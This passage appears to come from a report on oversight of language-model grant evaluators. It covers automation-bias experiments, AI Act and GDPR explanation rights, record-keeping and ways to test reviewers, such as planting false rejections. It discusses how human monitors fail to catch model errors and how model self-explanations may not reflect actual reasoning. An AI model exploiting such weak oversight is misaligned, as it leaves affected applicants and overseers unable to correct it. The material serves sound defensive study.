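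An evaluator's bias may be visible only across many cases, whereas a wrong diagnosis is a mistake about one patient. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied whether people correct this kind of bias. They asked 528 adults in the United States to choose candidates for job interviews. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs, and then picked three candidates. Two candidates were white men, two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic) with equally good CVs, and one was unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to pick both men from one group and one from the other.

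Participants received no AI advice in the first round. In the other three, they saw simulated AI recommendations that treated the two groups equally, moderately favoured one, or included only members of one group. The table gives the estimates for high-status jobs such as construction manager.

| Simulated advice | How often the advice favoured white candidates | How often participants favoured white candidates |
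|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Equal treatment | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Recommends only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Recommends only the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants treated the groups equally without AI recommendations, but when the recommendations were moderately biased, they reproduced the bias almost exactly. They resisted extreme bias only slightly. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor moved towards the group the AI favoured in some conditions. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, but those with more experience did not choose noticeably differently. The researchers discarded about a third of the rounds, mostly because participants chose the unqualified candidate or because of an error in how often the simulated AI recommended each group.

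Because the CVs were equally good, no single choice was a mistake. A participant with four minutes could sensibly use the advice to break a tie, and each decision would look reasonable to anyone who checked it. The discrimination appears only in the totals, as it did when the fund's evaluator treated thin budgets more harshly in informal applications.

Professionals in a European Commission experiment followed advice much less. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on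 how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

One group of professionals decided alone. Another had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. A third had advice from a "generic" system that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this system might lead them to discriminate. Everyone who received advice could see how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

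Even when the system graded one applicant much higher than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this "algorithm aversion", the opposite of automation bias. But the professionals were no more sceptical of the generic system, which discriminated, than of the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and the generic system led the professionals to discriminate against women and Italians.

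The two experiments differ in how closely people followed the advice, perhaps because Wilson and colleagues' equal CVs gave participants little other basis for choosing. In Gaudeul and colleagues' pairs, the applicants also differed in age, education, income and interview score, and the professionals had their own views about which of these mattered. For oversight, the overall rate of agreement matters less than whether people disagree more often when the advice is bad, because an officer who distrusts every verdict equally is no better at finding the 300 mistakes than one who trusts them all. People did not reliably disagree more often with bad advice in either experiment.

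These results also help explain why adding a human reviewer doesn't always improve a process. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together performed worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination tended to outperform people alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and to underperform the AI alone when the AI was better. The officer is therefore most useful on applications where she has information the model lacks, such as what a borrowed hall usually costs.

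### Reviewing without an answer key

A radiologist who misses a tumour may find out when the patient returns, but the officer rarely gets such feedback. She therefore can't learn from her mistakes as the radiologist can, and the fund can't easily measure how many she makes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. If this applies outside medicine, deference should be a particular problem for verdicts such as "well argued", which are hard to verify.

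People can also lose their independence on such questions without making any obvious mistakes. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) hired 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations by theme. The excerpts in the main experiment were about health and vaccines in New York, and the possible themes included "vaccine hesitancy" and the influence of friends and family. People often disagreed about which themes applied, even without a model's help. Some participants worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1.

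Those who saw suggestions took many of them, and the majority's labels moved towards the model's. The models appeared to perform better when the researchers used these labels to assess them. The suggestions did not save time. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt when working alone and 66 to 91 seconds with suggestions, although an extra question about the suggestions' helpfulness may account for some of the difference. Those who saw suggestions also felt more confident in their answers.

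Carelessness does not seem to explain the shift. The researchers included a few questions with clear answers, and participants who saw suggestions failed these about as often as those who didn't. A more likely explanation is anchoring, in which the first plausible answer a person sees pulls her own answer towards it. Unlike automation bias, anchoring doesn't depend on trust in machines, since a colleague's opinion can have the same effect. A suggested grade of 2 may make a 3 feel generous to the officer, even if she would have given a 4 without the suggestion.

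The closest experiment to the fund's situation took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment in which 72 experts and 156 community screeners made 3,002 decisions about 48 early-stage innovations. Some screened without AI, some saw AI recommendations without reasons, and some saw recommendations with a written rationale. In a later paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane and colleagues (2025) report that rationales increased reliance on the AI, as explanations often do. They also found some evidence that rationales led people to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential. A fund wants its human reviewer to rescue such projects, because its automated evaluator may undervalue them.

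Practice may not solve the problem either. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. It also gives examples of successful oversight, including child welfare experts who corrected incorrect advice. These experts often have information about a family that the algorithm lacks.

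### Rare errors, little time and weak authority

In most of these experiments, people saw many bad recommendations in a short time, but the officer would read for more than four hours, on average, between wrong rejections. If a better evaluator made only 75 mistakes in 7,500 rejections, she would read for nearly 17 hours between mistakes. If she caught half of the mistakes, each correction would take about 8 hours of reading with the present evaluator and 33 hours with the better one.

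Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research showing that as errors become rarer, the pay needed to keep people checking carefully rises sharply. This gives organisations a reason to let oversight weaken as their systems improve. They might rationally accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

Most funds would not pay for 1,250 hours of rereading. A fund with one officer and six weeks to send its letters has about 210 hours, or less than two minutes for each rejection. In that time the officer can read the rationale but not the application. The EDPS cites aviation research in which people tended not to look for contradictory information once a computer had offered a solution, and time pressure could make this worse.

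Reviewers can also lose their skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as one of several "ironies of automation" that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than people, then ask a person to check the machine's work. They also leave people with the hardest cases while taking away the routine work that would have kept them in practice. The EDPS gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its automated systems failed and the pilots could not fly the plane effectively by hand. An officer who spends three years approving a model's verdicts might likewise lose her sense of what an unusual but credible plan looks like. Her decline would be much harder to notice than a pilot's, because nobody has a set of correct verdicts to test her against.

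Finally, a reviewer may recognise an error and still be unable to correct it because of working conditions that better explanations would not change. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could override its classifications, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. Some managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated demands for repayment, performance targets rewarded staff for the number of notices they issued rather than for accuracy, and many staff processed the notices without proper review.

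A low override rate does not prove that reviewers are failing. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS notes that this may reflect justified trust but could also mean that officers were not exercising their own judgment. At the fund, where 4% of rejections are wrong, a perfect reviewer would agree with 96% of them, while a reviewer who approved every rejection without reading would agree with 100%. To tell the two apart, the fund would have to look at which verdicts each reversed.

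### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk. These include many systems for hiring, assessing creditworthiness and marking students' work. A system for assessing applications for a private charity's small grants to neighbourhood groups is probably not included.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Oversight measures should be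 proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and its context of use.

Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues explain that the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the support they need. The report also notes an exception, of unclear scope, for systems that perform only "a preparatory task". Software that sorts applications by postcode would seem to qualify. A system that recommends rejection is much harder to call preparatory if the officer accepts nearly all its recommendations.

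The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

The law gives overseers abilities and authority, but Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors they must catch. Even if a deployer trains its reviewers, warns them about automation bias and gives them a working override button, they might still miss most mistakes. The physicians in Pakistan had received much of this preparation. The Parliament Magazine's article therefore argues that the Act should require tests of human oversight itself.

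### Blame without control

A reviewer who has little influence over verdicts can still take the blame for them. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they protect the automated system by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. Chiodo and colleagues point out that this protection may allow a faulty system to stay in use.

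Suppose a local newspaper asks why the fund rejected a popular food bank, and the director replies that a member of staff reviewed every decision. The statement is true, but it directs attention to the officer, who had less than two minutes for the case and could not see page nine. The fund may then replace her or send her on a course without changing the page limit or the caseload, in which case she or her replacement will make the same mistake.

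The EDPS compares this to the label "pilot error", which can hide poor training, badly designed controls or pressure from an airline. But sometimes the person is also at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board faulted the driver for being distracted and Uber's design for not doing enough to keep her watching. Both can be held responsible, the driver for looking away and Uber for depending on her attention.

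Blame is fair only if the person had enough control and information to act differently. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer and Sterz similarly argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible for the outcome and has intentions that fit her role. On this view, to make someone responsible, an organisation has to give her the means to find errors and the power to correct them, not just add her name to a letter.

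However, greater involvement can make responsibility harder to assign. If the officer answers five questions during an assessment and the model does further work after each answer, a bad verdict may result from her answers, the model's work or both. Chiodo and colleagues consider this trade-off unavoidable, because the series of questions that makes the process easier to explain also spreads responsibility for the result. The fund could reduce the problem by recording each question and answer, but the record still might not show which contribution mattered most.

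Requiring human review can also make a weak system seem more acceptable than it is. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green argued that policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms often have this effect, because they assume people can do a job that research suggests they do poorly. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its form of oversight works before relying on that oversight.

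### Remedies and their evidence

Some of the most direct evidence supports warning reviewers about particular cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a rating and a red, amber or green light based on the average assessment of three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

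The trial did not separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The lights may also work better for errors that researchers insert than for errors that several models share. A green light on a wrong rejection would give the officer even less reason to open the attachment.

One promising way to prevent anchoring is for the officer to read the application and record pass or reject, with a reason, before seeing the model's verdict. The EDPS reports that some radiology departments encourage clinicians to work in this order, and says that it can reduce automation bias. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, participants who saw no suggestions produced labels less like the model's, which partly supports the idea but doesn't show whether people make better final decisions when the suggestion arrives later. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking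 Under Time Constraints* (2026) uses a design suited to this question, giving people access to a model early, late, throughout or not at all, and either enough time for the task or too little. A fund could use a similar design to learn whether judging first still helps when its officer is short of time.

Judging first requires a full reading of each application, so it is practical only with a smaller caseload. The fund has 500 rejected applications with attachments longer than eight pages, and 150 of those rejections are mistakes. Suppose the officer reads only these applications, with every page available, and catches 90% of the mistakes but still reverses 5% of the correct rejections. She then makes 135 corrections and about 18 new errors in 83 hours. This is far better than her result from rereading all 7,500, because mistakes are more common in this group and she has the pages that the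 model missed. She would still miss the other 150 mistakes, which are outside the group, so she also needs to read some cases from there. These figures are a reason to choose cases carefully, but they depend on her catching 90% of the mistakes, which the fund would have to test.

One way to test a reviewer is to plant errors. Airport security software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of real bags, and the screener learns immediately whether she caught or missed one. The EDPS recommends adapting the method to automated decisions but reports no measured benefit. The fund could add 40 falsely rejected applications to the officer's pile, such as one rejected for lacking an insurance policy that is in the file. If the officer caught 20, her true catch rate for errors of this kind would probably be between 35% and 65%. The fund would need to remove the planted cases before sending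 any letters.

Planted errors also make mistakes less rare, which may help her stay alert. However, the fund can plant only errors it is sure about. A reviewer who finds every missing insurance policy may still accept a poor verdict about an unconventional plan. For plans like that, the fund could use applications on which a careful panel has already agreed.

How well training works seems to depend on its content. The EDPS cites research in which people who experienced a system's failures during training showed less automation bias, whereas the 20-hour course did not protect the physicians from the inserted errors. The fund could therefore have new officers work through a model's past mistakes instead of only telling them that models make mistakes. The evidence for tests of unconscious bias is weaker. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, participants who took such a test before choosing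 candidates picked people who did not fit common stereotypes up to 13% more often than participants who took it afterwards, but none of the individual comparisons between the two groups was statistically significant.

Giving reviewers specialised roles could reduce the damage from wrong reversals. The officer would refer each doubtful rejection to a second reader, who would decide it without seeing her opinion. In the original example, she would refer 510 applications. Suppose the second reader passes 80% of the 150 deserving ones and 10% of the 360 others. The fund then makes 120 corrections and 36 new errors, compared with 150 and 360 when the officer decides alone, and the second reading takes 85 hours. The gain would be smaller if the same persuasive prose misled both readers. The EDPS recommends this "four-eyes principle", and the logic is sound, but these figures are hypothetical.

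The Polish and Australian cases are a strong argument for protecting a reviewer's authority to disagree, although neither tested a remedy. The fund could let the officer overrule the model without a manager's permission, stop counting how many cases she closes each day, and require a manager who reinstates a rejection to give written reasons. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, so formal permission may not be enough if staff believe the fund really wants speed. The interviewees also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. The fund could give the officer a short list of circumstances in which she must open the full application, starting with any attachment longer than eight pages.

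## What the affected person is told

The applicant usually receives only a letter, while the grants officer has the application and the model's rationale, even if she has little time to read them. The applicant's ability to spot a mistake depends largely on the letter's contents, and laws in several places now set minimum requirements for them.

### Four kinds of disclosure

| What the fund discloses | Example | What the applicant can do with it |
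|---|---|---|
| That it used a model | "A language model assessed your application." | Ask whether a person also read it, and find out whether the law gives her any rights |
| How the system works in general | "The model receives the form and the first eight pages of any attachment." | Put her budget near the front next time, or object to the limit |
| Why her application failed | "The model found no budget." | Point out that the budget is on page nine |
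| What would have changed the result | "With the budget on page three, the application would have passed." | Decide whether to reapply, and judge whether the difference should have mattered |

People learn nothing about the verdict from knowing that a model took part, but if they don't know, they have no reason to ask for more. Some organisations may not know either. The Dutch data protection authority checked a sample of debt collection agencies and thought some might well be making fully automated decisions without realising it, according to the Welingelichte Kringen news report *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus*.

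A general description also helps people other than the applicant. A journalist who knew about the eight-page limit could ask how many long applications had failed, which no applicant could work out from her own letter. But the description would not show whether the limit had affected a particular application. *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (Loredan, 2026) therefore pairs "global" explanations before a decision with "local" ones after it.

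A reason is useful only if it is specific enough to dispute. An applicant can disprove "the model found no budget," but if she is told "the plan lacks credibility," she has to guess what was wrong with it. Even a specific reason may not reflect what determined the verdict.

A counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have changed the result, can expose a problem that the stated reasons hide. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes a Finnish man whose loan application an automated system rejected. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or his mother tongue had been Swedish. A letter that cited only his low credit score might have been accurate, but it would have omitted that the score depended on his sex and language.

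### Working out what would have changed the result

The fund can look for a counterfactual the way researchers test rationales, by editing a copy of the application and running both versions several times. Suppose the original passes in 2 of 20 runs, and a copy with the budget moved to page three passes in 18 of 20. The fund can then tell the applicant with some confidence that the position of her budget made the difference.

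Many other edits might change the verdict, and the fund chooses which to try and which to report. Replacing "a couple of hundred quid for paint" with "£200 for paint" might be enough. The applicant would benefit from knowing this, but the fund may be reluctant to tell her because it would be admitting that its model penalised her way of writing.

Another common technique gives each factor a weight. A widely used version, called SHAP, is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the difference a factor makes over every order in which the factors could be added. Suppose the model gives these expected scores to four versions of an application, and the pass mark is 4:

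| | No named organiser | Named organiser |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Budget | 3.4 | 4.2 |

Adding a budget raises the score by 0.8 if the application names no organiser and by 1.2 if it names one, so the budget's weight is the average, 1.0. Naming an organiser adds 0.4 without a budget and 0.8 with one, so its weight is 0.6. An applicant with neither could receive a letter correctly stating that the missing budget counted most against her. If she then added only a budget, she would score 3.4 and fail again. She would have learned from a counterfactual explanation that she needed both.

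### The EU right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The leading judgment on what this right requires is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

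The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The agency argued that trade secrecy protected the rest.

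An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was insufficient. The agency provided nothing further, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already done enough. When CK challenged that decision, another court appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert said this included the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

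The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The complexity of a system does not excuse an organisation from explaining it. The Court added that, for profiling like CK's, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The right is meant to help people contest decisions, and the Court reasoned that they cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons for them.

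*The Right to Explanation* (2025), an article on the AI Act, treats the GDPR's information rules as mainly giving people information about automated processes, without a substantive right to a detailed explanation. The Court took a broader view, finding "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result.

The words "actually applied" also matter for language models, because they rule out a plausible explanation composed after the decision. CK still had no simple way to check what the agency told her. The Court required the agency to explain why the real result differed from the one it had sent her, but did not adopt the expert's list. If an organisation believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's rule that trade secrets normally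 justify refusing a request was therefore incompatible with EU law.

This procedure protects people from a blanket refusal, but it can be very slow. More than five years passed between the 2019 ruling and the Court of Justice's judgment, and the case then had to return to Vienna.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right generally does not help someone whose case a person has properly reviewed. Article 86 of the AI Act applies even if a person has the final say, provided that the organisation made the decision on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

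National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* warns that a hiring system may count as high-risk even where a person formally makes the decision. Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, an employer that used a high-risk system to reject an applicant would have to explain the system's role, including whether the recruiter had read her CV or had started from a ranking that put her last. But Article 86 does not expressly require the employer to tell her what would have changed the outcome, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

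The start date of Article 86 is uncertain. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, the same date as the duties for high-risk systems. The EU has since postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Legal 500's *A Human In The Loop, Data Under Control* (2026) identifies the law that postponed them as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

It is unclear from either date when Article 86 applies, because the article is in the Act's chapter on enforcement and remedies rather than its chapter on high-risk systems. If the postponement covers only the high-risk chapter, Article 86 may already apply. But that chapter also contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so the right may not cover any system until December 2027. Until a court or the European Commission clarifies this, a rejected job applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

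### The Dutch draft on opaque models

In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published draft guidelines on how organisations should explain automated decisions under the GDPR. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes two explanations that organisations would owe people. The general explanation, usually given before the decision, would cover the categories of data and the overall weight of each factor. The specific explanation, given on request, would cover the data used about that person, the weights and intermediate steps in their case, and how these led to the outcome.

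The AP also wants plain wording. It recommends a short overview with links to more detail, and cites an Amsterdam court ruling that words such as "may" and "possibly" are too unclear. PPC Land quotes the AP's example of a bad explanation, in which a loan applicant reads that she "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1". In the better version, she reads that the size of the loan she requested had the most influence.

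The harder question is which models an organisation can explain at all. The AP places them on a spectrum, with simple formulas at one end. One of its examples predicts the price of a house in Groningen:

price in euros = 100,000 + 5,000 × floor area in square metres

When a model adds €5,000 for each extra square metre of a house, anyone can see how size affects the result. Factor weights and counterfactuals can make larger models, including some neural networks, partly transparent, but the AP cites a study which found that no such technique yet explains a decision completely enough for the affected person to check it. For opaque models, the AP knows of no adequate technique. It tells organisations to establish whether they will be able to explain such a model's decisions before they deploy it.

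The AP also rejects asking a language model to explain itself. If a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9, the multiplication shows that the answer is right, but not how the model produced it.

Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) concludes that organisations using opaque models, such as large neural networks, are unlikely to meet their duties. If so, an organisation could almost never let a language model make a significant decision about someone by itself.

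The conclusion is plausible for a model that reads an application and returns a general grade, but less convincing for a pipeline that uses point-matching. With point-matching, the organisation could report every weight and intermediate result exactly, and quote the passage behind each match. It still could not explain why the model missed a budget, but the applicant would see that the model had missed it.

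The Court of Justice's remark about different data also gives organisations a possible way to explain a decision, since they can test edited copies of an application on any model they can run. The AP could reasonably reply that such tests cover only the changes someone thought to try and do not reveal the principles the model applied. However, the Court accepted that an explanation of this kind might be enough for a credit score.

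Companies may also find the draft hard to comply with. Hogan Lovells advised them to use the consultation, which closed on 26 May, to ask for clarification on feasibility, especially for complex or proprietary models. A company that rents a model can reveal its own prompt but has no access to the weights. The AP presented the draft at a conference in May. According to the notice for that session, CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the AP would publish the guidance later in the year. The final version could treat language models differently, and in any case it would not bind courts.

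### California and Australia

In California, a person's involvement in a decision can take it outside the disclosure rules, but only if the involvement is substantial. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decision-making require businesses to comply from 1 January 2027 when they make significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved only if she does all of the following:

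- She knows how to interpret and use the system's output.
- She reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The charitable fund's officer would probably fail the second requirement, because she has less than two minutes for each rejection and cannot see page nine. The rules generally cover for-profit businesses above a certain size, so they don't apply to the fund, but they would apply to a lender that worked the same way. The lender would have to tell people in advance how the system works and what rights they have, including any right to opt out. On request, it would have to explain the system's logic and how it used the output in the person's case. It could leave out trade secrets.

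The test is rightly based on what the reviewer does, since her presence alone proves little. However, the business holds most of the evidence about whether she analysed anything. A business that passes the test also does not have to make any of these disclosures, so an applicant might never learn that a model had recommended rejecting them.

Australia's rules cover more decisions but require much less information. From 10 December 2026, organisations subject to the Privacy Act must disclose certain uses of computer programs in their privacy policies. According to Mondaq's *Decisions In The Dark No More*, the duty applies when a program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it. Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026) reports that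 the regulator's guidance counts a program as "substantially" related if it is a key factor in a person's decision. A lender with a diligent human reviewer may therefore still have to disclose that it uses a model, even if it rents the model from another company.

The policy only has to list the kinds of personal information and decisions involved. A rejected borrower could learn from it that the lender uses programs to assess loans, but not why her own application failed.

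| Rule | Covers decisions that a person makes with a model's help? | What the person can learn | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Generally not | The procedure and principles applied to her data | Already applies |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for high-risk uses | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear: August 2026 or December 2027 |
| California | Only if the person's involvement fails the three-part test | How the system works, and its logic and use in her case | 1 January 2027 |
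| Australia | Yes, if the program is a key factor | The kinds of data and decisions involved | 10 December 2026 |

### The record a later challenge needs

An organisation can explain an old verdict accurately only if it kept the right records. The humanities grantees learned of DOGE's prompt only through their lawsuit. For each application, a fund should keep the following:

| Record | What it can show later |
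|---|---|
| The model's exact version and settings | Whether applicants in the same round faced different models |
| The full prompt, including any examples | Whether its wording set an unreasonable threshold |
| The rubric in force that day | Whether the fund applied the standard it had announced |
| The evidence the model received | Whether the software had removed page nine |
| The model's output, and the rule that turned it into a verdict | Whether the application narrowly missed the pass mark |
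| What the reviewer opened, decided and wrote | Whether a person considered the application itself |

The fund's record of the evidence needs to include the text as it was after the software had cut it. If the fund saves only the file that the applicant uploaded, anyone who checks later will see the budget on page nine and may assume that the model received it.

Storage costs very little, since 10,000 applications of about ten pages of plain text each take up roughly 300 megabytes. Privacy is a bigger concern. The files contain personal details about volunteers and the people they help, so the fund should set a date for deleting them, which has to fall after the last realistic challenge. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but six months would have been far too short for CK.

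### When nobody can rerun the model

Even with complete records, the fund may be unable to reproduce a verdict. Customers can no longer run old versions of commercial models once developers retire them. A product name may also refer to whichever version is newest, so a fund that recorded only the name would not know which model it had used.

While the old model is available, the fund can run a disputed application through it 20 times. If the application passes 12 times, the original rejection was largely a matter of chance. Once the developer retires the model, the fund has only the saved output and may be unable to tell a close case from a clear one. It could try a newer model, but a different verdict would be hard to interpret, because the old model might have made a mistake or the new one might be using a broader definition of "neighbourhood".

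After the old model is retired, the fund also cannot test new counterfactuals, such as whether the model would have passed the application with the budget on page three. The fund should run these tests before it sends the letters, or at least before the model is retired, and save the results. It could instead use a model with publicly available weights and keep a copy along with the software that runs it. Small differences in computer arithmetic can still change an occasional verdict, but the fund could repeat its tests.

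The fund can correct a verdict without reproducing it, since the officer can read page nine without a model. But it needs the old model to find out what caused the mistake and who else it affected.

### Documenting the evaluator with LLJ Cards

Records of individual cases do not explain why the fund chose its model or how well it tested the prompt. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for this information, with 45 questions on five cards. The form is for researchers and practitioners who use LLM evaluators and draws on earlier forms for documenting datasets and models.

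| Card | Some of its questions |
|---|---|
| Context | What is the task, who is the audience and what are the known risks? |
| Evaluation criteria | How did the designers choose the criteria, what do these miss and whose values do they embed? |
| Prototyping | Which models and prompts did the designers try, did they include hard cases, and when did they stop? |
| Pipeline | Which version did they use and when, with what settings and prompt, and how do they compute the score? |
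| Evaluation | Are the scores valid, what harm could wrong ones do, and what are the plans for maintaining or retiring the system? |

The cards use a distinction from measurement theory between a concept, the measures used to score cases and the resulting scores. At the fund, the concept is the trustees' standard that a project should benefit its neighbourhood and have a credible plan. The measure is the model with its prompt and rubric, and the score is the grade. Separating these helps a critic locate a fault. An applicant may accept the standard but object that the rubric misses informal ways of organising a project, or she may accept the standard and the rubric but object to her grade.

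The question about which prompts the designers tried is particularly useful because an honest answer would reveal prompt shopping. But the designers fill in the cards themselves, and someone who tried 30 prompts to get a particular result could list only the last. The cards also describe the pipeline as a whole, so the fund needs the case records to find out what happened to application 4,117.

### What disclosure costs

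Organisations often worry that people will exploit what they learn about how they are assessed. Applicants who learn that the fund requires liability insurance will buy it, as the fund intended. But if they learn that its model gives higher grades to budgets with pound signs, they will add pound signs without improving their projects. Disclosure therefore does the most damage when a criterion is a poor measure of merit, and the fund should usually fix the criterion. Applicants can also easily fake evidence for some good criteria, such as local support, so the fund may have to check that evidence independently.

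Keeping its criteria secret protects the fund less than it might seem, and may increase the advantage professional bid-writers have over volunteers. A professional who submits 50 applications a year can work out from the results what the model scores highly, but a volunteer who applies once cannot.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding an explanation in a pipeline like the fund's. A rejected applicant needs the rubric, the page limit and the reason for her rejection, all of which the fund can provide itself. She does not need the model's weights, which the developer may have good reason to protect. The AP's draft would let an organisation withhold part of an explanation to protect genuine trade secrets or prevent a concrete risk of manipulation. The organisation would still have to explain as much as it could, tell the person that it had left something out and why, and inform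 her of her right to complain.

An explanation can also satisfy people without informing them, as the one-sided arguments did in Palod and colleagues' experiment. If applicants are surveyed on whether their letters were clear, the fund could score well with letters that have the same flaw.

A better test is whether wrongly rejected applicants object more often than correctly rejected ones. Suppose every letter says only that the plan was not credible, and 10% of the 7,500 rejected applicants object. Of these 750 objections, 30 come from the 300 people the fund wrongly rejected. That is 4%, the same as their share of all rejections, so the letters have not helped anyone recognise a mistake.

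Suppose each letter states what the model found missing and which pages it received. Of the 150 wrongly rejected applicants with long attachments, 60% now object. The rate stays at 10% among the other 150 wrongly rejected applicants. Only 5% of the 7,200 correctly rejected applicants object, because more of them can see that the stated reason is true. The fund receives 465 objections instead of 750, and 105 of them, or 23%, come from people it wrongly rejected. These figures are invented, but the fund could measure the real ones by sending each version of the letter to a random half of its rejected applicants and having someone reread a sample of applications from both halves.

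## Challenging and correcting a verdict

An applicant who learns that the model found no budget can reply that the budget is on page nine. Her reply achieves nothing unless someone at the fund has to read it and can change the verdict. A decision is contestable if the people it affects can challenge the grounds for it and have it changed. An organisation can explain its decisions well without making them contestable.

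### What a challenge needs

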